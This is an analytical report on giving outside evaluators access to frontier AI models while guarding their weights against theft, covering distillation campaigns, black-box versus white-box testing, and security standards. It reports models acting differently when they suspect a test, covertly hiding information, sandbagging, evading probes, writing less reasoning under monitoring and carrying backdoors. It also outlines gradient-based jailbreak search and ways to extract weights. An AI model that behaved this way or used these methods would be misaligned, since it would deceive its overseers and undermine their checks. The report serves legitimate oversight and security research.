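A rival can collect a model's answers and train another model to imitate them, which is called distillation. Developers routinely distill their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. In a typical case, Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026, *Do Defenses Against LLM Extraction Work Across Attacks?*) sent between 100 and 10,000 prompts to a Llama model with 70 billion weights and used the answers to train a Llama model with 8 billion. The smaller model learned from text alone, without the larger one's probabilities or internals.

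The student model cannot be a copy of the original, since it has about one-ninth as many weights. Even a student of the same size would almost certainly have different weights, because many sets of weights can produce the same text. The student may also do badly on subjects the prompts did not cover, whereas someone who steals the weights gets all of the original model's abilities, including those nobody has thought to ask about.

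An evaluator's account could still be useful to someone trying to imitate the model. *DistillGuard* (2026) notes that the classical distillation method trains a student model on the teacher model's probabilities, while distillation through an API usually has only the text. The probabilities show how likely the teacher was to produce other words. Grey-box access to these probabilities would therefore give an evaluator more precise measurements, but it would also give a copier better training data.

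### The campaigns of 2025 and 2026

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) accused three Chinese companies of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed over 13 million of the exchanges to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek.

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) reports much larger numbers. Anthropic attributed 151 million exchanges to Alibaba and 23 million to Moonshot between May and July, and 12.1 million to DeepSeek in two weeks of July. At three kilobytes per exchange, Alibaba's exchanges would total about 450 gigabytes, nearly half the size of a one-terabyte weights file, though they contain no weights.

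These totals probably overstate how much training material the companies gained. According to Anthropic, Moonshot and DeepSeek passed some of their own customers' requests to Claude and returned its answers as their own, so part of the traffic was ordinary customer service. Another company, Zhipu, used most of the roughly three million exchanges that Anthropic counted over ten days in June to clean up data it had already collected. However, Anthropic found in its own experiments that distillation can bring large gains with fewer exchanges than these campaigns gathered.

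The NSA, CISA and FBI advisory *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026) supports the general picture. The agencies name six companies and say they have extracted billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024. Some details look wrong. The advisory says DeepSeek drew on GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 between late 2024 and mid-2025, but both models came out later in 2025.

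The accusations have critics in China. In *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*, published in the newspaper Global Times, Chen and Zhang (2026) quote Tian Feng, a former head of a research institute at the AI company SenseTime, who argues that distillation is common across the industry and that Anthropic wants to hold back Chinese competitors. Even if both points are true, neither explains the fraudulent accounts. Anthropic has a commercial interest in the dispute, and the counts and attributions are its own, so the exact numbers are less certain than the conclusion that copying happens on a very large scale.

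Anthropic says the distillation campaigns targeted models on general release, and that it saw no attempts against Mythos Preview or its successor Mythos 5, neither of which is open to the public. Evaluators' accounts are therefore a minor route for distillation at present. But a stolen evaluator account could be worth more than an ordinary one, because it may give access to a model's raw reasoning. Alibaba, Moonshot and DeepSeek tried hard to extract Claude's reasoning, and OpenAI gave METR the raw reasoning of GPT-5.6 Sol for its evaluation.

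### Rate limits and hidden probabilities

A rate limit caps the number of queries an account can send in a given time. Suppose an evaluator sends 200 prompts 3,000 times each to catch most failures that occur once in a thousand tries. That is 600,000 queries, four times as many as Anthropic attributed to DeepSeek in February. A limit low enough to stop a campaign the size of the one Anthropic described would also stop the evaluator.

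Limits work better against the attack on the final matrix. At one query per second, the evaluator would finish in a week:

600,000 queries ÷ 86,400 seconds per day ≈ 7 days

Extracting the matrix of gpt-3.5-turbo could take up to 400 million queries, or more than 12 years at the same speed. The evaluator still loses a week to the limit, and some evaluators get only a week with a model. Charnock and colleagues warn that rate limits may keep evaluators who have to use a model's public version from getting statistically significant results.

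A developer can also round the probabilities it returns. Suppose the API gives log-probabilities to one decimal place, and an evaluator adds up 300 of them to find out how likely a particular answer is. Most of the rounding errors cancel out. If they are independent, the typical error in the total is:

(0.1 ÷ √12) × √300 = 0.5

An error of 0.5 in a log-probability changes the estimated probability by a factor of about 1.6, which hardly matters to someone who wants to know whether a dangerous answer comes up once in a thousand tries or once in a million. But rounding offers little protection while logit bias remains available, since Carlini and colleagues recovered the scores without seeing any probabilities.

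Withholding probabilities hinders an evaluator much more, since catching a one-in-a-million answer without them takes about three million tries. Privacy is an argument for withholding them anyway. *What do your logits know?* (2026) found that the top 20 scores were enough to predict, better than chance, details of a model's input that the question had not asked about.

The leak that Carlini and colleagues found can also help outside evaluators. Finlayson and colleagues showed that a model's scores form a kind of signature, which changes when the developer updates the weights. An evaluator could use this signature to check whether the model on sale is the one they tested. Finlayson and colleagues therefore suggest that providers might choose to keep the leak. A developer who closes it should give evaluators another way to confirm which model they are using.

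### Query review and altered answers

Anthropic looks for signs of distillation in traffic patterns, such as huge numbers of similar prompts aimed at a few valuable abilities. A benchmark produces much the same pattern. Instead of loosening its alarms for evaluators, a developer could ask for their test questions in advance and flag any other prompts. But the developer would then know the questions, which defeats the purpose of some independent tests.

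Some evaluators also do not want the developer to keep their prompts. OpenAI has offered them "zero-data retention where needed", meaning it does not store what they send. This protects confidential test questions but leaves little to review later. Anthropic describes a platform that gave virologists access to Claude in countries Anthropic does not serve, and used a zero-retention service to hide the content of their work. A developer could record the number and size of an evaluator's requests and discard the text. This record would probably reveal bulk copying, but it could miss a thief who stayed within the evaluator's normal volume.

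Another approach is to make the answers less useful for training. The NSA, CISA and FBI recommend that companies subtly alter their responses to suspected distillers. *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* (Ma, Yeoh and colleagues, 2026) describes how to rewrite a model's reasoning so that the final answers stay correct but a model trained on the output learns less. Claude now provides a summary of its reasoning for the same purpose.

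This control could harm evaluators the most. OpenAI says that raw reasoning has helped assessors spot deliberate underperformance and scheming that they might not have found otherwise. A summary could leave out the sentence that reveals such behavior. Worse, if a developer's software misidentified an evaluator as a distiller and silently altered the model's answers, the evaluator would publish results that don't describe the model other people use. Evaluators need a written exemption from such changes, but that exemption makes their accounts more attractive to steal.

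It is also unclear how well altered answers work. *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* (2026) points out that earlier tests assumed an attacker who asks each question once and trains on the answer as given. Liu and colleagues tested defences against a more careful attacker, who paraphrases the answers or translates them into French and back before training. They found that defences worked better against some attacks than others.

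Watermarks may suit evaluators better. A developer hides a statistical pattern in the model's text and later checks whether a suspect model has picked it up. Ma and colleagues report detecting their watermark reliably, with almost no false alarms. Their method still rewrites the reasoning, though, so an evaluator who needs the raw version wouldn't get it. Watermarks also don't stop the copying, although they might show which account the text came from if each account had its own pattern. When the attacker in Liu and colleagues' study rewrote the text to weaken such patterns, the student model could also lose some of its ability.

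### Short-lived credentials

An API key is a long password that a program sends with each request. Anthropic describes criminals who stole one from a company's software supplier and used it for about three weeks to attack other organisations. A key that expired every 24 hours would have limited them to a day at most, unless they had also stolen the means of renewing it. Evaluators face this risk because their tests may run for days, so a program has to renew the key automatically, using a secret stored on the same computer.

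Expiry does little against the large distillation campaigns, because their operators replace lost accounts. One network had more than 20,000 at once. Expiry is more useful for evaluator accounts, because the developer creates them by hand for people it knows. Once a stolen account closes, the thief can't sign up for another with a false name and a stolen credit card.

Charnock and colleagues want evaluators to keep access to the same version of a model even after a newer one replaces it, so that others can repeat the tests. Closing the account when the contract ends cuts off that access. A developer can still close accounts and allow repeat tests if it keeps the old model available, issues a new, short-lived account for each repeat, and is willing to pay for the computers that run the model.

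## Why some evaluations need the model's internals

An evaluator with a query account can observe what a model does, but its answers are weak evidence for safety claims about what it would do in untested situations or about abilities it has but doesn't show. Many researchers think evaluators have to work with the model's internals to check such claims. If they are right, the evaluator's access has to include the weights.

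### The argument against relying on answers

Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) argue in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that there are too many possible prompts to test them all. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 100,000²⁰, or 10¹⁰⁰, prompts of just 20 tokens, more than the number of particles in the known universe. An evaluator can try only a tiny fraction of them, so testing can show that a failure exists but can't rule out failures on untried prompts.

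For example, someone who tampers with a model's training data can plant a backdoor that makes the model misbehave only when a prompt contains a certain phrase. An evaluator who does not know the phrase will see the model behave normally.

Black-box results can also mislead. A developer who knows the test questions can train the model to answer them well without fixing the underlying flaw. Asking the model to explain its answers does not help much, because language models' explanations often don't match how they reached those answers. An evaluator who sees a refusal may not know whether it came from the model or from a filter around it. The difference matters because someone who stole the weights would run the model without the filter.

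Three of the paper's authors worked at Apollo Research, which stands to gain from wider access for evaluators. All publicly disclosed outside tests of closed models up to January 2024 had used only black-box access with limited documentation, so the case for deeper access rested mainly on academic work with open models, though there is more evidence now.

### Models that suspect a test

In 2024 the main worry was that evaluators would choose the wrong prompts. Models have since become much better at recognising tests, an ability called evaluation awareness. When the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2, the model considered in 96 per cent of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation, which checks whether a model behaves as its developer intends. 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026) reports this figure in its account of the research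 behind AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026).

A model can consider this without changing its behaviour. If it writes the suspicion down, an evaluator who receives the raw reasoning can read it, so the 96 per cent alone is not a reason to give evaluators access to the weights. It matters more whether the suspicion changes the model's behaviour. To find out, an evaluator has to change the suspicion while keeping everything else the same.

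Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) describes an experiment of this kind with OpenAI's o3. When the researchers removed remarks about being in a test from the model's reasoning, its rate of covert actions, such as hiding relevant information, rose from 13.2 to 24.2 per cent. When they added such remarks, the rate fell from 24.5 to 18.6 per cent. An ordinary test of o3 would have understated the rate by almost half.

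The researchers needed permission to edit o3's reasoning, which a standard query account does not give. But reasoning is text, so a developer could let evaluators edit it without giving them access to the weights.

This method works only on suspicions that the model writes down, and models are writing down less. According to 凤凰网, AISI found that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can solve maths problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes without showing any working, up from about six minutes for earlier models. OpenAI also found that its agents wrote much less reasoning after it told them that a monitor was watching. An evaluator has to look at a model's activations to study what it doesn't write down.

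### Reading activations

Evaluators often read activations with a probe, a simple program trained to recognise one pattern in them. Suppose a model's activations consist of only two numbers, usually close to (3, 1) for prompts that are obviously tests and (1, 3) for ordinary conversations. Subtracting the second number from the first gives about 2 for tests and −2 for conversations, so this subtraction is a probe for evaluation awareness. Real probes combine thousands of numbers in much the same way.

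Anthropic examined Claude Mythos Preview with probes and a tool that turns activations into words. Apollo Research reports that these methods found unwritten awareness of being evaluated at a rate of 6.5 per cent, while the model expressed it in writing at a rate of only 0.8 per cent. An evaluator with access to only the text would have missed most of this awareness.

Anthropic scored how strongly Mythos 5.2's internal signs of evaluation awareness were connected to its choices. The awareness appeared to shape a concrete choice in 43 per cent of transcripts from an automated behaviour test, up from 36 per cent for Claude Opus 5.5 (cheema 2026, *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*). This is compatible with AISI's 96 per cent, since the two figures come from different tests and a model can consider that it is being tested without acting on the idea.

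Probes might also help show that a model lacks a trait. Casper and colleagues give the example of a model that panders to its users' politics. An evaluator could compare its answers to liberals and conservatives, but might never ask about the topic on which it panders. If no classifier could tell from the activations whether a user was liberal or conservative, the model could hardly be adapting its answers to the user's politics. But a capable model's activations probably reflect what users say about themselves, so evaluators will rarely get this result.

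A probe that finds nothing may have missed a pattern that is there. Researchers have fine-tuned models to evade previously unseen probes when a prompt tells them to, according to *AI safety at the frontier paper highlights of December 2025*.

Reading activations requires only read permission, but it can still expose the weights. Carlini and colleagues could not exactly recover a model's final matrix because they never saw the hidden vectors that went into it. Someone who records both a matrix's inputs and its outputs can work out the matrix with ordinary algebra. If a single weight turns 3 into 6, the weight must be 2. A matrix with 8,192 columns requires 8,192 sufficiently varied inputs, about the number of tokens in 11 pages of text. Rounding complicates this in practice, but Casper and colleagues warn that sharing this kind of data may let someone reconstruct the weights.

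Raw activations also take up a lot of space. LLaMA 65B has 80 layers, and each produces 8,192 numbers per token. At two bytes per number:

80 × 8,192 × 2 bytes ≈ 1.3 megabytes per token

At that rate, the activations for about 330 answers of 300 tokens each are as large as the model's whole weights file. An alarm based only on the volume of outgoing data would have trouble distinguishing this research from theft.

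### Changing activations

An evaluator can also change activations while the model runs, which is called steering. In the two-number example, adding (−2, 2) turns (3, 1) into (1, 3), so the model continues as though it were in an ordinary conversation. If it then behaves worse, its good behaviour probably depended on recognising the test.

Apollo Research reports that Anthropic tried this on Claude Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview and saw some increase in certain kinds of misaligned behaviour. Steering can disturb a model in other ways, so an evaluator should compare the result with the effect of a random change of the same size. For Mythos 5.2, cheema complains that Anthropic published almost nothing about how evaluation awareness changed the model's behaviour, which makes the 43 per cent hard to interpret. Apollo Research wants outside evaluators to have the same steering tools as a developer's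 own staff. With those tools, evaluators could measure the effect themselves.

Steering needs write permission, but only for the activations. They disappear after the run, and the weights stay as they were.

### Computing gradients

Gradients let an evaluator search for harmful prompts much more efficiently. The evaluator adds filler tokens to a request that the model refuses, then uses gradients to estimate which replacement tokens would make the model more likely to comply. The evaluator tries the most promising replacements, keeps the best one and repeats. The resulting prompt often looks like gibberish, and a person would be very unlikely to think of it.

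Black-box evaluators can get some of this power by using open models. Casper and colleagues note that several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 came from researchers who used gradients to find prompts on open models and then tried them on the closed ones. But if these prompts fail, the evaluator cannot tell whether the closed model is robust or merely different from the open one.

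Computing gradients requires only read permission. A prompt search can run next to the model and return only the prompts it finds. But gradients for the weights contain one number for every weight, so a full set takes up about as much space as the model.

### Fine-tuning and editing weights

Developers sometimes try to remove dangerous knowledge from a model after training, a process called unlearning. A model that answers badly afterwards may have lost the knowledge or may just have stopped showing it. A little further training (fine-tuning) can help an evaluator tell which.

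Che, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, tested this on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an open model with eight billion weights. They used eight unlearning methods to suppress its knowledge of hazardous biology and saved eight versions from each. They also included one version published by another team, for a total of 65 models. They tried to bring the knowledge back with 11 attacks, five that changed only the prompt and six that tampered with the activations or weights.

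The original model got 70 per cent of a set of multiple-choice biology questions right, and guessing gives about 25 per cent. These are the scores for four of the methods, using the best version of each:

| Unlearning method | After unlearning | Best prompt attack | Best tampering attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Representation rerouting | 26% | 28% | 66% |
| Erasure of language memory | 24% | 38% | 71% |
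| Random misdirection | 26% | 34% | 57% |
| Tamper attack resistance | 28% | 29% | 36% |

An evaluator who could only change prompts might have concluded that rerouting had removed the knowledge, but fine-tuning could restore nearly all of it. Tamper attack resistance withstood fine-tuning much better, but its models often had difficulty writing fluent text.

On 64 of the 65 models, the better of two fine-tuning attacks did at least as well as the best prompt attack. Che and colleagues then tried private prompt attacks from AISI, which only some of the team knew about, and fine-tuning matched or beat those on 60 models.

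The attacks also took very little fine-tuning, at most 128 examples and 16 gradient steps, each of which adjusts the weights once. For six of the eight methods, a single step raised the score by more than 25 percentage points. The strongest attacks trained the models on biology papers, which may have taught them a little, but one step is far too little to teach a model the subject from scratch.

The 65 models have limited variety, since they all come from one small model and most are successive versions of one another. Fine-tuning can also overstate the danger from a closed model whose users can't retrain it. Che and colleagues compare it to testing a building with a heavier load than it will ever carry. Adding tampering results to those from known prompt attacks only modestly improved their predictions of the worst prompt attack on a model, raising the correlation from 0.77 to 0.83. However,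 fine-tuning directly measures the danger from a model that might be stolen, because a thief could fine-tune it too.

Further training may also expose sandbagging, where a model deliberately does badly on a test. *AI safety at the frontier paper highlights of May and June* summarises a 2026 experiment in which training on weak examples and weak rewards recovered 86 to 99 per cent of the hidden ability. It did not work on models that could tell they were in training, so a model's awareness of its situation can undermine this method too.

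An evaluator who can edit a model's weights can switch off part of the model and see whether a behaviour stops. If it does, that suggests the part helped cause the behaviour. Che and colleagues used pruning, which sets the least important weights to zero. Its effects were correlated with the success of prompt attacks, so pruning may warn of attack prompts that nobody has found yet.

Both fine-tuning and editing need write permission, but a developer can apply the changes to a temporary copy and delete it afterwards. Some fine-tuning leaves the original weights untouched and trains a small set of extra ones alongside them. In most cases, the evaluator needs much less data back than the operation could produce:

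| Operation | Permission | What the evaluator may need back | What it could return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading activations | Read | Probe scores | Raw activations |
| Changing activations | Write, for one run | The model's answers | The answers and raw activations |
| Computing gradients | Read | Prompts that worked | One number per weight |
| Fine-tuning | Write, on a temporary copy | Test scores | The retrained model |
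| Editing weights | Write, on a temporary copy | Test scores | The edited model |

### When black-box tests are enough

Many tests of dangerous capabilities do not need access to the model's internals. AISI tested Mythos Preview's hacking skills with security puzzles and multi-step simulated attacks. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports significant progress on the simulated attacks. If a model completes such an attack, evaluators know it is capable of doing so without examining its activations.

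Evaluators can also learn a lot from a model without safeguards, as SecureBio did when it tested the railfree version of GPT-5.6 Sol. Charnock and colleagues think black-box access to such versions can reveal dangerous capabilities before release while keeping security strong. They add that seeing the raw reasoning can help an evaluator tell whether a model is refusing or lacks the ability.

According to *Evaluation Awareness*, by the AI policy think tank IAPS, Apollo Research, METR and CAISI lack both the time and the access they need for rigorous tests. Another month of black-box testing uses more of the developer's computing power and may delay a release, but it doesn't create a new way to reach the weights.

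*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues more broadly that black-box access is the minimum any evaluation needs. Such access carries less risk than deeper access, and its results are supposedly guaranteed to match how the system behaves in practice. The o3 experiment undermines that guarantee for tests of a model's propensities, since o3 behaved better when it thought it was being tested. For capability tests, the guarantee holds only for successes, because a model can fail on purpose but cannot fake success at a well-designed task.

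In 2021, Google told the European Union that there would always be better ways to verify an AI system's performance, such as testing inputs and outputs, than direct access to its source code. Casper and colleagues call this unsubstantiated. The claim is also limited to source code, from which an evaluator can learn very little about a model's weights.

A sensible policy would start by giving evaluators black-box access to a model with few safeguards, and plenty of time to test it. If they find a dangerous capability, the developer knows the model needs protections, and deeper access may add little. If they find nothing, and the developer wants to use that result to justify releasing the model, the evaluators have good reason to ask for access to fine-tuning and activations. Charnock and colleagues similarly reserve white-box access for cases such as large jumps in capability, and consider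 black-box access suitable for minor updates.

### What "weight-level access" can mean

People use "weight-level access" for arrangements with very different risks of theft. In the most restricted one, the evaluator requests operations through an interface and the developer's software runs them. For instance, the evaluator might send 128 training examples and ask for the retrained model's test score. OpenAI has let customers fine-tune GPT-3.5 this way without seeing its weights. But an evaluator who invents a new method has to wait for the developer to add it and explain the test to the company under evaluation.

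An evaluator who runs their own code beside the weights can record any activation or edit any layer, even if the developer didn't plan for it. But the code has to read the weights to work, so a few extra lines could copy them into the results. The developer then has to rely on checks of the code and of whatever leaves the machine.

With a copy of the weights, evaluators can do all this on their own computers, keep their methods private, and repeat the tests years later, even if the developer has withdrawn the model. However, the developer no longer has technical control over where that copy goes.

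Casper and colleagues use the term "de facto white-box" for access that lets evaluators run any process on a model but not copy its weights. In their comparison, such access supports every attack, interpretability method and fine-tuning test that full white-box access does. The deeper access they argue for therefore doesn't require handing over the weights, although they say that designing a flexible and secure enough interface is still an open problem.

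The LLaMA leak shows how quickly shared weights can become public. Meta approved researchers case by case, under a licence that ruled out commercial use, but a link to the files appeared on the forum 4chan about a week after Meta announced the model. Meta had already sent the weights to approved researchers, so the leaker did not need to move through its network to get the files.

Approving each researcher could not remove this risk, because a single leaked copy would expose the weights. Suppose a developer gives copies to 100 research groups, and each has a 1 per cent chance of leaking its copy. The chance of at least one leak is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63 per cent.

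### The chain with the weights in scope

The invented chain for a partner whose scope excluded the weights gave an intruder a 0.01 per cent chance a year of reaching them. Now suppose that the evaluator runs code beside the weights. The account still has a 10 per cent chance of compromise, but the intruder no longer has to get through the network. Only the export controls, which check what leaves the machine, stand in the way. If they fail 5 per cent of the time:

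0.10 × 0.05 = 0.005

That is 0.5 per cent a year, 50 times the earlier figure, because the developer has deliberately let the evaluator past the barriers that made the earlier chain look so safe. If the evaluator holds a copy of the weights on the compromised machine, the export controls offer no protection either, and the risk is 10 per cent.

The comparison makes the old arrangement look slightly safer than it was. An intruder who took over the shared identity system could bypass the old barriers too, which brought the total risk to about 0.21 per cent. If that route stays open, the total is now about 0.7 per cent, a little over three times as high. With 20 evaluators on the same terms, the chance that at least one account leads to a theft is 1 − 0.995²⁰, or about 9.5 per cent a year.

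A developer in this position should spend its money on the export controls rather than the gateway. Halving the failure rate of the export controls would cut the 0.5 per cent figure to 0.25 per cent, while making the gateway twice as hard to escape would not change it.

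## Which attackers the weights must withstand, and what rules ask of developers

The last calculation assumed that export controls fail 5 per cent of the time, but the failure rate depends on the attacker. A foreign intelligence service can get past barriers that would stop an amateur every time. A claim that weights are safe therefore means little unless the developer says which attackers it covers.

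*Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 study by the American research organisation RAND, provides a scale for such claims, and some developers now use it in their safety policies.

### RAND's five security levels

RAND interviewed 32 experts, 14 of them senior staff at frontier AI companies, and listed 38 ways to steal weights, from cracking a password to bribing an employee or sending soldiers into a data centre. Attackers have used the vast majority of these methods against organisations.

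Some of these routes run through partners. Hackers based in China used a subcontractor's stolen credential to enter the network of the US government's personnel office, in a breach that affected tens of millions of background-check records. An investor can also push a company into a collaboration that gives a hostile organisation legitimate access.

RAND sorted attackers into five groups by their skill and resources, and defined a security level for each:

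| Level | Attackers it should stop | Independent layers of security |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Not specified |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making opportunistic attacks | Not specified |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates, industrial spies and insiders | 2 |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state hackers | 4 |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | 8 |

Each level includes all the measures of the levels below it. A level describes the whole system, because strength in one place, such as excellent firewalls, does not make up for weakness in another, such as a forgotten spare copy of the weights.

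The number of layers rises quickly because RAND assumes that capable attackers will break some of them. The layers must be independent, so a developer cannot reach SL4 with four barriers that one administrator's account could open.

SL2 doesn't cover insiders, although RAND considers them one of the biggest risks to a system at that level. SL3 is therefore the lowest level that offers any protection against a dishonest evaluator who works with the weights. It requires authorised people to use the weights only through software that makes copying harder, so giving an evaluator a copy doesn't fit this design. RAND also didn't include testing by outsiders among the five settings it considered. The closest is a model that another organisation runs on its own premises.

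At SL5, weights that are not in production use stay on a network with no outside connections. Even this most extreme form of segmentation can fail. Many classified government networks automatically test whether their isolated machines can reach the internet. One expert told RAND that such networks had about 300 unintended communications a year.

The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2, but their views on the top two levels ranged from thinking that SL3 measures would stop everyone to thinking that nothing would seriously hinder the most capable states. They also disagreed about how many people should have access to the weights. Some said the weights could not be secure unless access was limited to the low tens of people, which would leave little room for outside evaluators. RAND concluded in 2024 that SL5 was not yet possible and that reaching it would probably require help from national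 security agencies.

### Where developers stand in 2026

*Closing the AI Security Gap* estimates that leading developers are at roughly SL3, which would stop criminals and insiders but not a determined state. This is the clearest public estimate for 2026, but it is one commentator's judgement, and no published audit supports it.

Anthropic has adopted some measures that go further. Its February 2026 risk report describes a rule that only approved programs may run, which RAND lists under SL4, and a cap on outgoing data. RAND wants hardware to enforce that cap, but Anthropic enforces it in the network, where an intruder who controls the right equipment might be able to remove it. OpenAI may be taking similar steps but has published less about them.

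RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) extends the scale to the techniques and know-how behind a model. RAND writes that most frontier developers "might already be implementing" the measures at the lower levels. The "might" reflects how hard it is, even for specialists, to establish what developers do. Segmentation protects techniques and know-how badly, because a brief conversation can be enough to pass on a training technique, and an evaluator who receives detailed documents along with white-box access will learn some techniques.

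METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* notes that every policy it studied commits the developer to protecting weights against increasingly sophisticated thieves as models become more dangerous. Google DeepMind's framework recommends security levels from SL2 to SL4, depending on what a model can do.

SL3 may also offer less protection than it did in 2024. RAND graded attackers partly by their expertise, and AI models now supply some of that. *Closing the AI Security Gap* reports that the time between discovering a software flaw and confirming a way to exploit it fell from 9.7 months in 2022 to 10 hours in 2026. A criminal group with a good model may now be capable of attacks that RAND expected only from states.

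Developers' checks on their partners have sometimes been poor. In 2026, Anthropic disclosed that roughly 50,000 people had used its models through human feedback platforms over eleven months with the filters against biological weapons switched off, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Outside vendors had vetted these people, and many of the vendors had screening too weak to stop even the first category of attacker that Anthropic plans for. The contractors could talk to the models but had no access to the weights, so the episode does not lower the SL3 estimate.

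### Who counts as an insider

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sets stricter security standards for more dangerous models. Its ASL-3 standard commits the company to being "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights". In late 2025, the attackers it covered included criminal groups, corporate espionage teams and ordinary employees. It excluded states that target Anthropic specifically and "sophisticated insiders", defined as insiders who have access, or the right to request access, to systems that process the weights.

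Habryka (2025), who runs the online forum LessWrong, argued in *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* that the company was breaking this promise. Anthropic's models run in many data centres that belong to Amazon, Google and Microsoft. If an executive at one of these companies ordered a theft, its staff could alter the access logs and work on the machines undisturbed. A competent team with that much physical access could probably extract the weights. The standard covers this kind of theft because it would be corporate espionage, and the team would not be insiders because they don't work for Anthropic.

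Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy security chief, replied that the company applied ASL-3 protections in all its cloud environments. He later pointed to a May 2025 update that had removed sophisticated insiders from the standard. Holden Karnofsky, also of Anthropic, agreed that the update put Habryka's scenario out of scope. He doubted that the cloud companies had teams for stealing from their partners, or that their executives would want such thefts. Habryka also thought a theft unlikely, and gave about a 6 per cent chance that any of the three would attempt one within a year.

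Karnofsky then clarified that he had taken "sophisticated insiders" to mean people with authorised access to the weights, and was not sure why the policy referred to systems instead. On his reading, cloud staff who could reach the machines but were not authorised to access the weights were in scope after all, and he had the impression that Anthropic was highly protected against them.

This largely concedes Habryka's point about scope but leaves open whether those staff could get the weights out. Another participant cited Amazon's Nitro System, which gives Amazon's own staff no way to log in to customers' machines. The security firm NCC Group reviewed it and found no gaps in that claim. Habryka answered that attackers with unlimited access to hardware have a long record of success, and that Anthropic had itself published a paper on the extra protections data centres would need. These claims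 can both be true, since someone with physical access to a machine may be able to extract its data even if it blocks every login. Clinton said he could not discuss specific partnerships, so outsiders cannot settle the question.

The argument also affects evaluators. Three possible tests for an insider sort the people around a model quite differently:

| Person | Works for the developer | Can reach machines that process the weights | Has authorised access to the weights |
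|---|---|---|---|
| The developer's accountant | Yes | No | No |
| An engineer who trains the model | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A cloud company's technician | No | Yes | No |
| An evaluator whose code runs beside the weights | No | Yes | Yes |
| An evaluator with a query account | No | No | No |

On Karnofsky's reading, an evaluator whose code runs beside the weights is a sophisticated insider, which the 2025 standard did not cover. If only employees count as insiders, the same evaluator is an outsider, whom the standard might cover. "Partner" is just as vague, since it can mean a company that hosts the machines, tests the model or supplies people to rate its answers. Nobody can check a claim of protection against insiders or partners until the developer defines those terms.

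Anthropic has since revised the policy. According to *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a commentary on the new version, Anthropic's security must now protect against insider threats. Anthropic also recommends that the industry guard against insiders, including the chief executive, and names RAND's SL4. This is a much stronger commitment, but it answers Habryka only if "insider" includes the cloud companies' staff.

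### The Access–Risk Matrix

RAND's scale starts from the attacker. The RUSI study by Hurel and colleagues starts from what a developer lets an evaluator do. Its Access–Risk Matrix has a row for each of eight types of access. The columns cover seven security risks and one outcome, weaponisation, in which someone uses the model to cause real harm. These are the ratings for five of the rows and six of the columns:

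| Access | Model theft | Model manipulation | Safety bypass | Accidental exposure | Stolen credentials | Lingering access |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sending queries | Medium | N/A | High | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Reading internals | High | N/A | Medium | High | Medium | N/A |
| Writing to internals | Medium | High | High | Medium | Medium | High |
| Training data | N/A | Medium | Low | High | Medium | N/A |
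| Computing infrastructure | Medium | Medium | Low | Medium | High | High |

A "high" rating means the access is a main route to the harm and the attack would be much harder without it, not that the attack is likely. Queries rate "medium" for theft because Hurel and colleagues count distillation as theft, although it copies a model's behaviour rather than its weights.

Hurel and colleagues consider writing to internals the riskiest access overall. An attacker who can change the weights could plant a backdoor or remove the model's safety training, and every later user would get the altered model. This danger largely disappears if the evaluator changes only a temporary copy. For weight theft, however, reading is more dangerous than writing, and the ratings reflect this.

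The row for reading internals, rated "high", covers both an evaluator who can read the whole weights file and one who gets only selected activations. A developer that relied on that rating alone might refuse both.

Hurel and colleagues say that stolen credentials and lingering access make every type of access more dangerous. This is convincing, but their matrix does not apply it consistently. It marks lingering access as not applicable to reading internals, though a forgotten account that can read the weights is an obvious danger. It also marks stolen credentials as not applicable to the tools and connections around a model, a category that includes login tokens. The accompanying list of controls has no entry for model manipulation, though that risk is central to the case against write access.

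The ratings rest partly on the views of the study's 39 experts. The authors call them indicative and expect others to revise them. Google supported the study and, as a developer, has an interest in how much access evaluators get. Because the study largely sets aside misbehaviour by the model itself, a developer could address every cell and still be unprepared for a model that tries to leave its test environment. The study is most useful as a checklist for negotiations over access, where both sides can use it to find risks they have overlooked.

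### Access and security in the EU's rules

The EU's AI Act, passed in 2024, requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them and assess their risks. The voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice sets out how to comply. Developers who sign it commit to giving independent evaluators "sufficient access, information, time and resources". Hurel and colleagues note that this includes access to a model's internal components and to versions without safeguards, where appropriate.

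The Code also commits signatories to protecting their models against theft and to stating which kinds of attackers their security should stop. METR (2025) offers companies a template for the framework documents that describe these measures. The template has one section on security and another on independent external assessors. A company could fill in both without explaining how an assessor can work with the weights while the security measures stay in force.

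The Code doesn't define "appropriate", so it leaves open whether evaluators should get activations or only answers, whether they may run their own code, and who decides when developer and evaluator disagree. A developer could offer a query account, say that anything more would endanger the weights, and claim to have met both commitments. The danger would sometimes be real, but the developer has a commercial reason to claim it every time, and the evaluator usually can't inspect the security arrangements that supposedly rule out deeper access. The British government found in 2025 that evaluators "struggle to access the information they need", partly because of such security concerns.

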